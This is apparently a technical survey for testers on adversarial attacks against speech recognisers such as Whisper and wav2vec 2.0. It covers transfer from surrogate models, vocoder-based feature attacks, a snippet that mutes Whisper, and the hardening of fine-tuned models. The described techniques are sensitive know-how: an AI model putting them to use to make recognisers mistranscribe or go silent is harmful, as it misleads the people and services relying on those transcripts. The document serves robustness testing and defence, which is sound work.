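Momentum changes the direction of each step by adding an accumulated record of earlier gradients to the current one. Directions that recur from step to step build up, and brief fluctuations partly cancel. Variance tuning also corrects the current gradient using gradients at nearby points. Both methods came from image research, and Gao and colleagues applied them to speech.

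They also proposed a speech mask, which multiplies the gradient by 1 where a detector finds speech and by 0 elsewhere. Their detector trims only the beginning and end of a recording, so the attack still alters pauses between words. The masked attack changes fewer samples under the same cap, so a larger budget can't explain any improvement in transfer.

Each attack ran for 50 steps on two Whisper and three S2T models, with each model in turn as the surrogate and the other four as targets. The table gives the target's WER for some of these pairs on LibriSpeech at 30 dB. WERs on clean audio were between 3% and 6%.

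| Surrogate → target | PGD | Momentum | Momentum and variance tuning | Speech mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-tiny → Whisper-base | 43.8% | 56.0% | 47.3% | 48.1% |
| Whisper-base → Whisper-tiny | 53.5% | 53.8% | 51.1% | 51.2% |
| S2T-medium → S2T-small | 39.5% | 42.0% | 40.9% | 65.9% |
| S2T-small → Whisper-tiny | 12.6% | 15.9% | 12.2% | 24.9% |
| S2T-large → Whisper-base | 14.2% | 19.5% | 17.5% | 29.7% |

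The mask helped most when the surrogate was an S2T model, while momentum did better between the two Whisper models. The mask's gain also depended on the recordings. For S2T-medium and S2T-small, adding the mask to PGD raised the WER by 26 points on LibriSpeech but only 6 on LJ Speech, from 37.7% to 44.0%. A tester can't assume that the best attack in one paper will be the best for a new target.

### A joint loss over several models

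Another remedy is to raise a weighted sum of several surrogates' losses. The models' gradients then reinforce one another where they point in the same direction.

Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4, 0, 0), and two surrogates have gradients (3, 0, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 4). Each surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.36 with the target's. Their sum, (6, 0, 4, 4), has a cosine of 0.44. Adding more surrogates of the same kind, each with a component of size 4 in its own dimension, brings the cosine closer to 0.6. It can't go higher because no surrogate shares the second component of the target's gradient.

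When an attack adds up the gradients of several surrogates, a model with a very large gradient can dominate the sum. Guo and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this, using DeepSpeech and two other open recognisers as surrogates. One used the gradient of a randomly chosen model at each step. The other used all three but reduced each model's weight exponentially as its gradient grew. With each method, they made 20 adversarial music clips covering four commands. On average, commercial services recognised the command in about 14 of the clips made with random choice and 12 of those made with weighting. Three earlier attacks, each built on one model, averaged between 1 and 4. Twenty clips are too few to rank the two new methods. The earlier attacks are also harder to compare because the researchers didn't hold them to a common loudness.

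Fang and colleagues combined convolutional and Transformer surrogates. Each round of their attack goes through the models in a new random order, and each model's update takes account of the models before it. They report that every targeted attack succeeded on 16 open recognisers, at an average SNR of 19.7 dB. The earlier transfer attack they list for digital audio succeeded about 30% of the time.

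This result is hard to compare with the others because their attack starts with synthetic speech of the chosen command, mixed into the recording at low volume, rather than with silence or noise. A target might therefore recognise some of the quiet command even without any optimisation. Playing the target the same recording with only the quiet command added, at the same SNR, would show how much of the success came from the surrogates.

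### Attacks on more general features of speech

The extra loss term that Jin and colleagues add to existing attacks compares the altered audio with a different recording, of someone speaking the attacker's chosen text, in the early layers of WavLM, a model trained on unlabelled speech:

total loss = original attack loss + β · (1 − cosine similarity of the two recordings' features)

Here β sets the weight of the new term. The experiment used DeepSpeech2 as the surrogate and 200 LibriSpeech recordings. Adding the term to Carlini and Wagner's attack raised its success rate on Whisper-large-v3 from 29.5% to 60.0%. The average SNR fell only from 8.84 to 8.83 dB.

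An SNR of 8.8 dB means the perturbation has about 13% of the speech's energy, far more than in the 30 dB tests. A network that predicts how listeners would rate audio gave these files about 1.7 out of 5 both with and without the extra term, so the term did not worsen the sound, which was already poor. Jin and colleagues report no random-noise control, which matters at this volume because ordinary noise may account for some of the errors. They also compared feature models and layers by their success on Whisper, so the target's output influenced the attack's design.

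Deng and colleagues targeted patterns in very short stretches of speech. They cut the audio of each phoneme, the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes words, into three pieces and shuffled them within the phoneme. On the shuffled speech, the WER rose from 2% to 20% for their wav2vec 2.0 model and from 2% to 24% for the Conformer. The models still recognised most of the words, so Deng and colleagues concluded that recognisers depend mainly on local sound patterns.

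Deng and colleagues' attack adds the gradients of three shuffled copies, each weighted by one third, to the gradient of the unshuffled audio. On 300 LibriSpeech recordings, this raised the Conformer's WER to 24.5%, about twice the plain attack's 12.4%. On CRDNN, a recogniser that combines convolutional and recurrent layers, the WER rose from 15.8% to 26.3%, though one of the seven older attacks in the comparison reached 30.2%. The attack could change each audio sample by up to 0.03, more than eight times Gao and colleagues' larger cap. On recordings as loud as theirs, a perturbation that used the full 0.03 on every sample would have an SNR of about 11 dB. Deng and colleagues give neither an SNR nor listening results for these attacks.

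### Rebuilding speech from altered features

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* describes an attack that adds nothing directly to the waveform. A WavLM encoder E turns the recording into a sequence of features, the attack adds a perturbation δ to them, and a vocoder V, a network that generates sound from speech features, rebuilds the audio:

x_adv = V(E(x) + δ)

The size of δ may be at most 10% of the size of the original features. The gradient runs from the surrogate, Whisper-small, back through the vocoder to δ. Two penalties discourage jumps between neighbouring frames and extra energy above 6,000 Hz.

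On LibriSpeech, the rebuilt audio gave WERs of 53.0% on Whisper-large, 39.8% on a HuBERT model and 42.1% on a wav2vec 2.0 model. The team reports that, averaged across the target models, its attack raised WER by 26.6 points more than the strongest earlier attack. The individual results appear mostly in charts, so readers can't recompute this average exactly.

The comparison allowed perturbation size to vary. The team tried several strengths for each attack and rejected any setting that scored below 2.5 on one of three automatic predictors of listeners' ratings. It then kept the setting that gave the highest WER on the surrogate. The table shows the results for the main attacks.

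| Audio | WER on Whisper-small | DNSMOS | NISQA | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.8% | 3.07 | 3.71 | 3.76 |
| PGD | 61.1% | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.31 |
| Momentum | 77.7% | 2.80 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| Momentum and variance tuning | 78.8% | 2.76 | 2.52 | 2.53 |
| Rebuilt from altered features | 75.4% | 2.95 | 3.53 | 3.59 |

By these scores, the new attack didn't gain its advantage by making the audio sound worse. The two momentum attacks did slightly more damage to the surrogate and had lower predicted quality, but still transferred less well. However, choosing settings by the surrogate's WER favours attacks that fit the surrogate closely, and a different setting might have transferred better. The new attack also used a second open model, WavLM, which the waveform attacks did not. The result is good evidence that waveform attacks miss some weaknesses, but the 26.6-point advantage was not measured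 at equal loudness.

### Controls

Every adversarial recording needs a clean counterpart that has gone through the same processing. For the vocoder attack, this means rebuilding the audio without trying to cause errors. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* did this by removing the attack term from the loss, and the WER was 6.6%, compared with 4.8% for the original recordings. Rebuilding therefore accounts for only about 2 of the roughly 70 percentage points that the attack adds to the WER.

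A second counterpart contains random noise at the same SNR. Gao and colleagues tested white noise, babble, music and natural sounds on LibriSpeech, and none changed the WER by more than 0.4 points from that of clean audio. Their white-noise results at 30 dB are identical for the two collections, which suggests a copying error, but the results at 35 dB support the same conclusion.

Testers should also give random noise as many tries as the attack. If a tester makes ten adversarial versions of a recording and reports the most damaging, the control should be the most damaging of ten noise versions. If each noise version has an independent 3% chance of causing a failure, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of the ten will. Comparing the attack with a single noise version would therefore overstate the attack's advantage over noise.

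The audio should also pass through the finished product's processing. A phone service may lower the sampling rate and compress the call with a codec, which discards detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. Either step can remove part of a perturbation. When Guo and colleagues reduced the sampling rate of their 20 clips to between 5,200 and 6,000 Hz, no commercial service recognised the command in more than two of them. A rate of 5,200 Hz keeps only frequencies below 2,600 Hz, which damages ordinary speech too, so the clean and noise versions need the same processing.

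This kind of processing weakens some attacks more than others. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, filtering out high frequencies cut the WER PGD caused on Whisper-small from 61.1% to 16.3%, but the WER from the vocoder attack fell only from 75.4% to 68.4%. In the same paper, when 100 recordings were played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded on smartphones, the WER was 7.5% for clean speech and 78.2% for adversarial speech.

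Testing only uncompressed files can overstate the damage an attacker could do through the real product. However, an attacker who knows how the product processes audio can include that processing in the optimisation. If the tester did not do the same, a low score after compression may understate the damage that attacker could do.

### What listeners notice

SNR does not depend on where the perturbation falls in time and frequency. A loud sound can hide a quieter one at the same moment and a nearby frequency, so one perturbation can be much more noticeable than another with the same SNR.

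SNR can also be very low when listeners would hear little or no difference. Most listeners would not notice if a sound wave were turned upside down, so that each sample x became −x. But the change to each sample is −2x, which has four times the energy of the speech, so the SNR is −6 dB. A vocoder also changes the exact shape of the wave while keeping the speech similar, so SNR is a poor way to compare its output with additive noise.

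Automatic quality scores avoid this problem, but they only predict human judgements. In a listening test, people can compare the clean and altered versions, judge the altered version alone or write down what they hear. Comparing the two versions is the strictest test of whether a change is audible. Judging the altered version alone is closer to real use, where nobody has the clean version. Transcription shows whether the words are still clear, which matters because missing words that people can't understand either is hardly a fault in a recogniser.

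*Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports a listening test in which ten volunteers did all three tasks. They heard no difference in 86% of pairs and no marked distortion in 92% of the clips they judged alone. Their transcripts of the adversarial speech had a WER of 5.5%, so the words were clear to people, although Whisper-small got most of them wrong. The paper reports listening results only for its own attack, so they can't show whether it was less noticeable than the earlier attacks. A fuller test would include those attacks and some pairs of identical clips, to catch listeners who answer "no difference" every time.

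### Weak attacks and apparent robustness

A low WER in a scoring run can mean that the target is robust or that the attack was poor. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* gives an example, testing an adversarially trained Whisper-small with attacks made on the ordinary Whisper-small.

| Audio sent to the hardened model | WER |
|---|---|
| Clean | 5.7% |
| PGD | 8.7% |
| Momentum | 16.2% |
| Momentum and variance tuning | 30.3% |
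| Rebuilt from altered features | 71.3% |

A tester who used only PGD would have seen the WER rise by 3 points and might have approved the model for release. The rebuilt audio raised the WER by more than 65 points and had higher predicted sound quality than the PGD audio.

The same uncertainty affects claims about whole types of model. Xie and colleagues tried four attack variants on Whisper-small using a surrogate trained with CTC. All four left its WER within about 1.5 points of the 4% clean figure, and the researchers thought the main reason was Whisper's design, not the attacks. But Gao and colleagues raised the WER of Whisper-base from 4.5% to 29.7% with an S2T surrogate, and to 56.0% with Whisper-tiny as the surrogate. The two studies used different sizes of Whisper and different attacks, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the second shows that Whisper's design alone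 doesn't prevent transfer.

The tester can check the frozen audio by sending it to another open model that resembles the target, played no part in making the audio and is already known to be vulnerable. If that model also transcribes the audio correctly, the tester should improve the attack before drawing conclusions about the target.

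## Testing a model fine-tuned from a public one

Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser on speech from their own language or field and keep the new weights private. The public model, called the base model, is then an unusually close surrogate because the private model started from its weights. Any attacker can also download the base model.

Nafez and colleagues studied this case with four base models. Two were versions of Whisper, Whisper-medium and Whisper-large-v3-turbo, the second of which OpenAI optimised for faster decoding. The other two, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 and MMS-1B, use CTC. MMS-1B has about a billion weights and comes from a project that covers more than 1,000 languages. The researchers fine-tuned each base model separately on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, which gave them twelve private models. The speech came from Common Voice 24, a Mozilla collection of sentences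 that volunteers read aloud. The researchers used about 30 hours per language for training and 4 hours for testing.

They made the adversarial audio entirely on the base model, using 50 steps of PGD with momentum to raise its loss on the correct transcript. The attack halved its step size whenever the loss went ten steps without improving. They kept the signal-to-noise ratio at 27 dB or higher and didn't query the private model until the audio was finished.

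### Damage from the base model's perturbations

The table gives WERs averaged over the three languages. In both "attacked" columns, the perturbations come from the base model.

| Base model | Base model, attacked | Fine-tuned model, clean | Fine-tuned model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 143.4% | 15.6% | 93.4% |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 148.3% | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 114.7% | 18.3% | 100.4% |
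| MMS-1B | 137.4% | 15.9% | 93.1% |
| Average | 136.0% | 16.4% | 92.6% |

Fine-tuning gave some protection, since the private models made fewer errors than the base models on the same kind of audio. Even so, the WER of the least affected private model, the Polish Whisper-large-v3-turbo, rose from 9.6% to 68.4%. Loudness doesn't explain the higher error rates, since much louder babble raised the WERs of three Polish models by only 3 to 10 points.

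Nafez and colleagues describe the transferred attack as nearly as strong as a white-box one. However, they did not attack the twelve ordinary fine-tuned models using those models' own gradients, so the strength of a white-box attack on them is unknown. This hardly matters for a release decision, because a transcript with a WER above 90% is already useless. It matters more when a developer wants to measure how much a defence has improved the model.

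### Larger fine-tuning sets

Nafez and colleagues found that fine-tuning on much more data only slightly reduced the weaknesses a model inherits from its public base model. They trained Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech, more than thirty times as much as in their main experiment. They saved a copy of each model after 30 hours of speech and then at every further 100 hours, and attacked each copy with adversarial audio made on the base model. The WER on clean speech fell steadily, but the WER under attack fell by only 4 to 5 points, to about 82%.

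Very small training sets gave similar results. Whisper-medium models fine-tuned on about 2.5 hours of Finnish and 2.3 hours of Vietnamese, plus artificially varied copies of the same recordings, had WERs of 96.3% and 94.3% under attack.

This is probably because fine-tuning leaves the private model's gradients well aligned with those of the base model. The saved copies all came from a single pass through the data, so the experiment varied the amount of speech but not how strongly training changed the weights. A higher learning rate or newly added layers might weaken the transfer more. Developers can check this for their own models with little compute. The base model never changes, so they can make the adversarial audio once and test each saved copy on it as training proceeds.

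### Evidence from other research groups

All of these figures come from one research group, and the closest independent evidence comes from somewhat different experiments. In *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) took a public encoder, kept its weights frozen and trained a small recogniser on top of it. Their attack used only the encoder, changing the audio so that the encoder's features moved as far as possible from those of the clean recording. The attacker did not need to know what task the whole system performed.

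They ran the attack three times, each on 100 recordings, with a clean WER of 0%. The table gives the average WER.

| Source of the perturbation | Recogniser built on wav2vec 2.0 | Recogniser built on HuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| The same public encoder | 19.2% | 26.8% |
| The other public encoder | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Random noise, equally loud | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The attack also worked on systems that do not transcribe. When a system that identifies the purpose of spoken commands used wav2vec 2.0 as its encoder, the attack cut its accuracy from 100% to 56%. But because the encoder stayed frozen, the attacker had an exact copy of most of the target. The experiment therefore confirms that a shared part is a weak point, but it does not show how much of the weakness remains after training changes that part.

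Olivier and colleagues tested models whose shared weights did change, and they tested targeted attacks, which Nafez and colleagues did not. They compared three versions of wav2vec 2.0 base that started from the same pretrained weights and were then fine-tuned on 960 hours, ten hours or one hour of transcribed speech. Targeted attacks transferred between these versions scored 43% to 81% by character, on the scale where two unrelated sentences score 15% to 20%.

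Shared weights made the most difference when the surrogate was weak. Perturbations from the ten-hour version scored 64% and 81% on the two models that shared its pretrained weights, compared with 13% and 6% on two separately pretrained large models. Perturbations from the 960-hour version scored 43% on the ten-hour version, about the same as perturbations from the separately pretrained large models. Sharing pretrained weights can therefore help an attacker who wants the model to output particular words, though a strong surrogate with different weights may work as well.

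There is also recent evidence from images. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They compared pairs of detectors that matched in other respects. Under one of their two attacks, the success rate was about 21 percentage points higher when the surrogate and target had the same kind of pretraining. Under the other, sharing an architecture mattered most and raised the success rate by 22 points. These results support the speech findings only indirectly, because detectors with the same kind of pretraining did not always have the same starting weights.

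### Hardening the fine-tuned model

When the attack came from the base model, standard adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model on perturbations computed against itself, reduced the average WER across the twelve models to 42.8%. Nafez and colleagues' method reduced it to 27.8%. Both methods raised the average WER on clean speech, from 16.4% to 20.3% with standard adversarial fine-tuning and to 18.9% with Nafez and colleagues' method.

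Their method trains on clean speech and on perturbations. Half of the perturbations, chosen at random, come from the base model alone. The rest use a mixture of the two models' gradients, with the private model's share growing at each step until it equals the base model's. A penalty also keeps the private model's internal representation of the perturbed audio close to the base model's representation of the clean audio. At 22 dB, the training perturbations were louder than those in the test, but many came from the same base model.

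Nafez and colleagues also tried filtering the audio before an ordinary fine-tuned model transcribed it. For the Polish Whisper-medium, a speech denoiser cut the WER under attack from 86.7% to 64.2%. A stronger filter used a diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it together with much of the perturbation. This filter cut the WER under attack to 51.8% but raised the clean WER from 9.6% to 23.1%. They optimised the perturbations without either filter, so an attacker who included the filter in the optimisation might do more damage.

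### Closer surrogates

An attacker who suspects that a model has been hardened can train a better surrogate than the public one. Nafez and colleagues imitated an attacker who knows the defence but has neither the private weights nor the private recordings. They started from the same base model and applied the same defence using other speech in the same language, taken from Multilingual LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. They then computed perturbations on the resulting model.

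They also trained a surrogate on the target's own training data, so that it differed from the target only in its random seed. The table compares these attacks on four models hardened with their method.

| Source of the perturbation | Polish Whisper-medium | Polish wav2vec 2.0 | Portuguese Whisper-medium | Portuguese wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean speech) | 12.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
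| Base model | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| Surrogate with the same defence, other data | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| Surrogate with the same defence and data | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| The target itself (white-box ceiling) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

On the Polish Whisper-medium, perturbations computed on the base model raised the WER by 12 points over clean speech, while those computed with the target's own gradients raised it by 45.5. A developer who tested only with the base model would have seen about a quarter of the white-box increase. Perturbations from the surrogate trained on audiobooks produced about 70% of it.

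Access to the private recordings added much less. In all four cases, attacks made with the surrogate trained on the same data raised the WER by only 4.4 or 4.5 points more than attacks made with the surrogate trained on other data. Agreement this close is surprising for single training runs, and repeating the experiment with several random seeds would show whether it is real. But if the figures are roughly right, keeping the training data secret gives little protection against an attacker who knows the base model and the defence.

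The surrogate trained on the same data still fell 7.6 to 9.3 points short of the ceiling. Nafez and colleagues attribute this to chance differences in training, which give even near-identical models partly different weaknesses. A developer can't close this gap by imitating the target more carefully, so measuring the ceiling requires the target's own gradients.

The experiment does not show why the trained surrogates did so much better than the base model. They had learned from more speech in the target's language and had also gone through the same defence. Attacking with a surrogate that had only ordinary fine-tuning in that language would separate the two effects.

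The choice of surrogate mattered far more than the choice of attack method. Nafez and colleagues tried eight methods on the base model, including the speech mask from Gao and colleagues and a version of PGD with 1,000 steps, and the resulting WERs on the hardened Polish Whisper-medium ranged from 22.5% to 26.0%. Attacking one saved copy of the trained surrogate gave a WER of 44.1%. Attacking six copies together raised it only to 46.4% and took about twelve times as much gradient computation.

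However, all these methods add a small perturbation to the waveform. A different kind of attack, which rebuilds speech from altered features, raised the WER of another hardened Whisper model above 70%, although plain PGD had barely affected it. Nafez and colleagues' models have not been tested against that kind of attack, so they could still be highly vulnerable to attacks other than the eight methods, even though the results for those eight differed little.

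### Surrogates held out from training

Nafez and colleagues also trained models on the base model's perturbations alone, without the mixed gradients or the extra penalty. These models show what can happen when training and testing use the same surrogate. The table gives average WERs for Polish and Portuguese versions of Whisper-medium, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS-1B. The last row leaves out MMS-1B.

| Source of the perturbation | Training on base-model perturbations only | Standard adversarial fine-tuning | Full method |
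|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 38% | 24% |
| Surrogate trained by the attacker | 57% | 45% | 43% |
| The target itself | 66% | 58% | 58% |

Training on the base model's perturbations alone gave the best result against attacks from the base model and the worst against both stronger attacks. A developer who tested only with the base model would have chosen the version that an attacker with a better surrogate could damage most. The full method's advantage over standard adversarial fine-tuning shrank from 14 points against the base model to 2 against the trained surrogate and none against the target's own gradients.

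These comparisons are between hardened models. Without a white-box figure for the ordinary fine-tuned models, we can't calculate how much each defence improved robustness. The improvement may be considerable even for the models trained only on the base model's perturbations. But the change in ranking shows that a score against the training surrogate can't replace a score against other attackers.

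The release test therefore needs surrogates that were not used in training. An older experiment with images supports this but also shows that not every held-out surrogate is useful. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) trained image classifiers on perturbations from three or four public models, then attacked the classifiers with all 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attack methods. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy was 70.6% under the attacks used in training and 63.0% under the most damaging of the 264.

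Sitawarin and colleagues emphasise how well the defence generalised to models it was not trained against. When they attacked a defended classifier using its own gradients, its accuracy fell to 0%. Holding out other public models would have missed this collapse, showing a loss of less than 8 points. Their tests also did not include a surrogate trained with the defence. They acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate and might get past the defence.

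The kinds of public model in the training set had a large effect on robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues grouped the models by whether their developers had trained them normally, on corrupted images, or against one of two types of perturbation. Dropping the only model trained on corrupted images, or the only one trained against one of the perturbation types, cut accuracy under the strongest attack by about 30%. Testing with a held-out surrogate that closely resembles the training surrogates is therefore likely to give a reassuring score, even when a surrogate with a different training history might expose a weakness.

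For a fine-tuned speech model, a developer could keep the base model in the test, because attackers will try it, and add at least two held-out surrogates. One would start from the same base model and be trained with the developer's own defence on different speech. The other would have a different kind of training. This takes a moderate amount of compute. Nafez and colleagues needed about 21 hours on one consumer graphics card to train Whisper-medium on 30 hours of Polish with their full method.

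The developer should also keep one surrogate unused until the final test, so that its results can't influence decisions about training. Nafez and colleagues tried three limits on the private model's share of the mixed gradients. Attacks from their trained surrogate on the Polish Whisper-medium gave WERs of 48.5%, 44.1% and 45.2%. They chose the setting that gave 44.1%, partly because of these results, and reported the same 44.1% in their main comparison, so that surrogate was not fully held out. The effect was probably small, since the same setting gave a similar 44.7% on Portuguese. But a developer who tries dozens of settings this way could overstate the model's robustness much more.

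The release report should list each surrogate's result separately. Mamede and colleagues found that their two attacks had average success rates of 7% and 20% across all surrogates. When they took the most damaging perturbation for each image from either attack, the rate was 64%, even though they had excluded surrogates with the target's exact architecture or its full set of manipulated training images. Choosing the best of many attempts after seeing the results favours the attacker, so 64% is an upper figure for that set of surrogates. But the averages alone would have hidden that most images had at least one perturbation that worked.

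### Knowing which base model to use

In all of Nafez and colleagues' tests, the attacker knew which public model the target was fine-tuned from. The developer always knows this, but an outside evaluator may not, and a wrong guess can make the target look much safer than it is. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, attacks made on the wrong encoder caused less than a third as many errors as attacks made on the correct one. Attacks can transfer even less between models with different designs. In Xie and colleagues' tests, attacks made on CTC surrogates barely changed Whisper-small's transcripts.

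A developer can't rely on attackers guessing the wrong base model, because an attacker who can send several recordings can make one using each plausible base model and needs only one to work. An outside evaluator can test a list of candidate base models the same way, but if none of the recordings causes many errors, the right base model may be missing from the list.

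## Choosing surrogates when the target's design differs or is unknown

Many closed speech models have no public base model, and developers often keep the models' designs private. The tester's surrogates may then differ from the target in architecture, training data or both. If adversarial audio made with the surrogates has little effect on the target, the target may be robust, or the surrogates may have been too different from it.

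### Transfer between CTC models and to Whisper

Xie and colleagues measured transfer between two self-supervised CTC models, wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT-Large, and from both of them to Whisper-small, which has a very different design.

The attack imitates someone who disrupts live speech. A generator receives the first one to four seconds of a LibriSpeech recording, a transcript of that opening and a language model's prediction of the next words. It produces a perturbation for a three-second window that starts 0, 0.5 or 1 second after the opening ends. With four opening lengths, there are twelve timing settings. The SNR inside the window is 20 dB, and the WER covers the whole recording, including the unperturbed speech.

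| Surrogate | Model tested | Mean WER over twelve settings | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | wav2vec 2.0 | 21.4% | 11.3% to 35.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | 11.3% | 5.0% to 19.1% |
| HuBERT | HuBERT | 19.2% | 12.7% to 27.2% |
| HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | 8.4% | 3.9% to 12.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper-small | 4.4% | 4.1% to 4.9% |
| HuBERT | Whisper-small | 4.4% | 4.1% to 5.2% |

On clean audio, the word error rate was about 2% for the two CTC models and 4% for Whisper. Perturbations from wav2vec 2.0 kept about half of their effect on HuBERT, and perturbations from HuBERT kept a little over a third of theirs on wav2vec 2.0.

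Xie and colleagues suggest that wav2vec 2.0 is the better surrogate because its pretraining produces features that are easier to separate. They have no direct test of this, and wav2vec 2.0 did better in only eight of the twelve settings. They advise developers to worry more about attack audio generated with wav2vec 2.0 than with HuBERT, even when the deployed model is HuBERT. Their figures don't support that advice for HuBERT, whose WER averaged 19.2% under attacks generated with HuBERT but 11.3% under attacks generated with wav2vec 2.0.

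They tried two more attacks on Whisper, both built on wav2vec 2.0. In one, the generator received wav2vec 2.0's transcript of the window instead of the language model's guess. The other added one fixed perturbation to every recording. Across all four attacks, Whisper's mean WER was between 4.4% and 4.6%, at most about half a percentage point above its clean figure. The median WER inside the altered window was 0%. The fixed perturbation had raised HuBERT's mean WER to 8.5%, so it did affect a model other than its surrogate.

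### Whether Whisper resisted the attacks

Xie and colleagues conclude that Whisper's architecture is the cause, because changing the attack and the surrogate made no difference. Their proposed explanations are that Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged passage, that its spectrogram input differs from the raw waveform the CTC models use, and that its encoder has access to the clean audio on both sides of the window.

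These explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't confirm them. All four attacks came from self-supervised CTC models, so none of the surrogates resembled Whisper. Under the gradient formula, the result could mean that Whisper's gradient is short, or only that it is poorly aligned with the surrogates' gradients. The clean audio around the window can't explain much of the difference between the models, because the Transformers in wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT can use it too.

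Attacks have transferred between different kinds of model. Gao and colleagues damaged Whisper-base's transcripts using an S2T surrogate, and Olivier and colleagues used wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT to make audio that disrupted recognisers that had no self-supervised pretraining. These results make a general barrier between the two kinds of model unlikely, but they don't show that Xie and colleagues' perturbations should have worked on Whisper-small.

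### Attacks with Whisper's own gradients

A white-box attack on Whisper follows the target's own gradient, so it avoids the problem of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, ran such attacks on every size of Whisper then available. Their untargeted attack used 200 steps of PGD on 75 LibriSpeech recordings. For comparison, they included a Transformer trained only on LibriSpeech, and also tested all the models on white noise as loud as the speech.

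| Model | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | Attack, 40 dB | Attack, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper-base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Whisper-small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper-medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Whisper-large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |
| LibriSpeech Transformer | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |

Whisper-small, which Xie and colleagues found almost unaffected, had a WER of 75.4% under the 35 dB attack. White noise with about 3,000 times the energy of that perturbation raised its WER less. The LibriSpeech Transformer had nearly the same WER as Whisper-small under attack but a much higher WER in white noise. Whisper's large and varied training set seems to have made it more robust to noise but not to untargeted attacks.

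Olivier and Raj also tried to make the models output one fixed sentence. They tested only 17 recordings and succeeded on 53% to 100% of them, depending on the version of Whisper. The larger multilingual versions needed louder perturbations.

The two results aren't directly comparable, because Olivier and Raj altered the whole recording and Xie and colleagues altered only three seconds of it. Loudness doesn't explain the gap, however. In a 12-second recording of steady volume, a three-second perturbation at 20 dB has an SNR of 26 dB over the whole recording, so it has about eight times the energy of a perturbation at 35 dB. Training Xie and colleagues' generator against Whisper-small itself, with the same window and loudness, would show whether the surrogates were the problem. They were if the WER rose sharply, whereas a WER still near 4% would show that Whisper resists this kind of attack.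 Xie and colleagues leave white-box tests on Whisper to future work.

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, attacked the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 under the same conditions, using 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings. They first scaled every recording so that its loudest sample was 1. They also tested random noise with the same per-sample cap as the PGD perturbations.

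| Cap on the change to each sample | Whisper, noise | Whisper, attack | wav2vec 2.0, noise | wav2vec 2.0, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.2% | 38.5% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.005 | 5.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 17.4% |
| 0.01 | 5.6% | 82.1% | 4.4% | 23.2% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 95.5% | 5.2% | 34.1% |

At every cap, Whisper did far worse than wav2vec 2.0, though a developer who had seen only the transfer results would have expected Whisper to be safer. The attack may have suited Whisper better, so this doesn't prove that wav2vec 2.0 is the more robust design.

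*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) provides a closer comparison, because its transferred and white-box attacks had the same form and loudness. Whisper stops transcribing when it generates an end-of-text token. Wong and Shen optimised a 0.64-second audio snippet that, when placed before a recording, makes Whisper generate that token first and return an empty transcript. They used recorded talks and the small and tiny English-only versions of Whisper.

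| Snippet made on | Empty transcripts from Whisper-small | Empty transcripts from Whisper-tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 94.8% | 0% |
| Whisper-tiny | 0% | 80.4% |

Each model was highly vulnerable to its own snippet and unaffected by the other's. A tester using either model as the only surrogate for the other would have reported no failures. Most of these results come from single runs, but *Beyond Waveform Robustness* gives separate evidence that such attacks can be severe. An earlier version of the muting attack raised the WER of an undefended Whisper-small to 99.5%, close to the 100% that empty transcripts would produce.

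Attacks therefore don't always transfer between models in the same family. In Gao and colleagues' tests, ordinary PGD transferred well from Whisper-tiny to Whisper-base, unlike the muting snippets here. The model sizes differ, but the goal of the attack probably matters too, because PGD can succeed by causing many different mistakes, while the muting attack has to produce one particular token at one particular moment.

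### Parts of the target that a surrogate lacks

The muting attack also has no direct equivalent on a CTC model, which has no end-of-text token, so a set of CTC surrogates could never produce it. More generally, a surrogate can't supply gradients for a part it doesn't have.

Tests of a multilingual target need at least one surrogate that detects the language, because an English-only surrogate would miss weaknesses in language detection. The multilingual versions of Whisper identify the language before transcribing unless the user specifies it. Olivier and Raj used 30 steps of PGD to push Whisper-medium towards the wrong language, at an SNR of 45 dB. The WER rose above 100% on Armenian and Lithuanian speech, which made up little of Whisper's training data, and could reach 75% or more in Czech, Danish and Indonesian. They also made a single perturbation that raised the WER by 20 to 40 points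 on unseen recordings, at an SNR of almost 40 dB.

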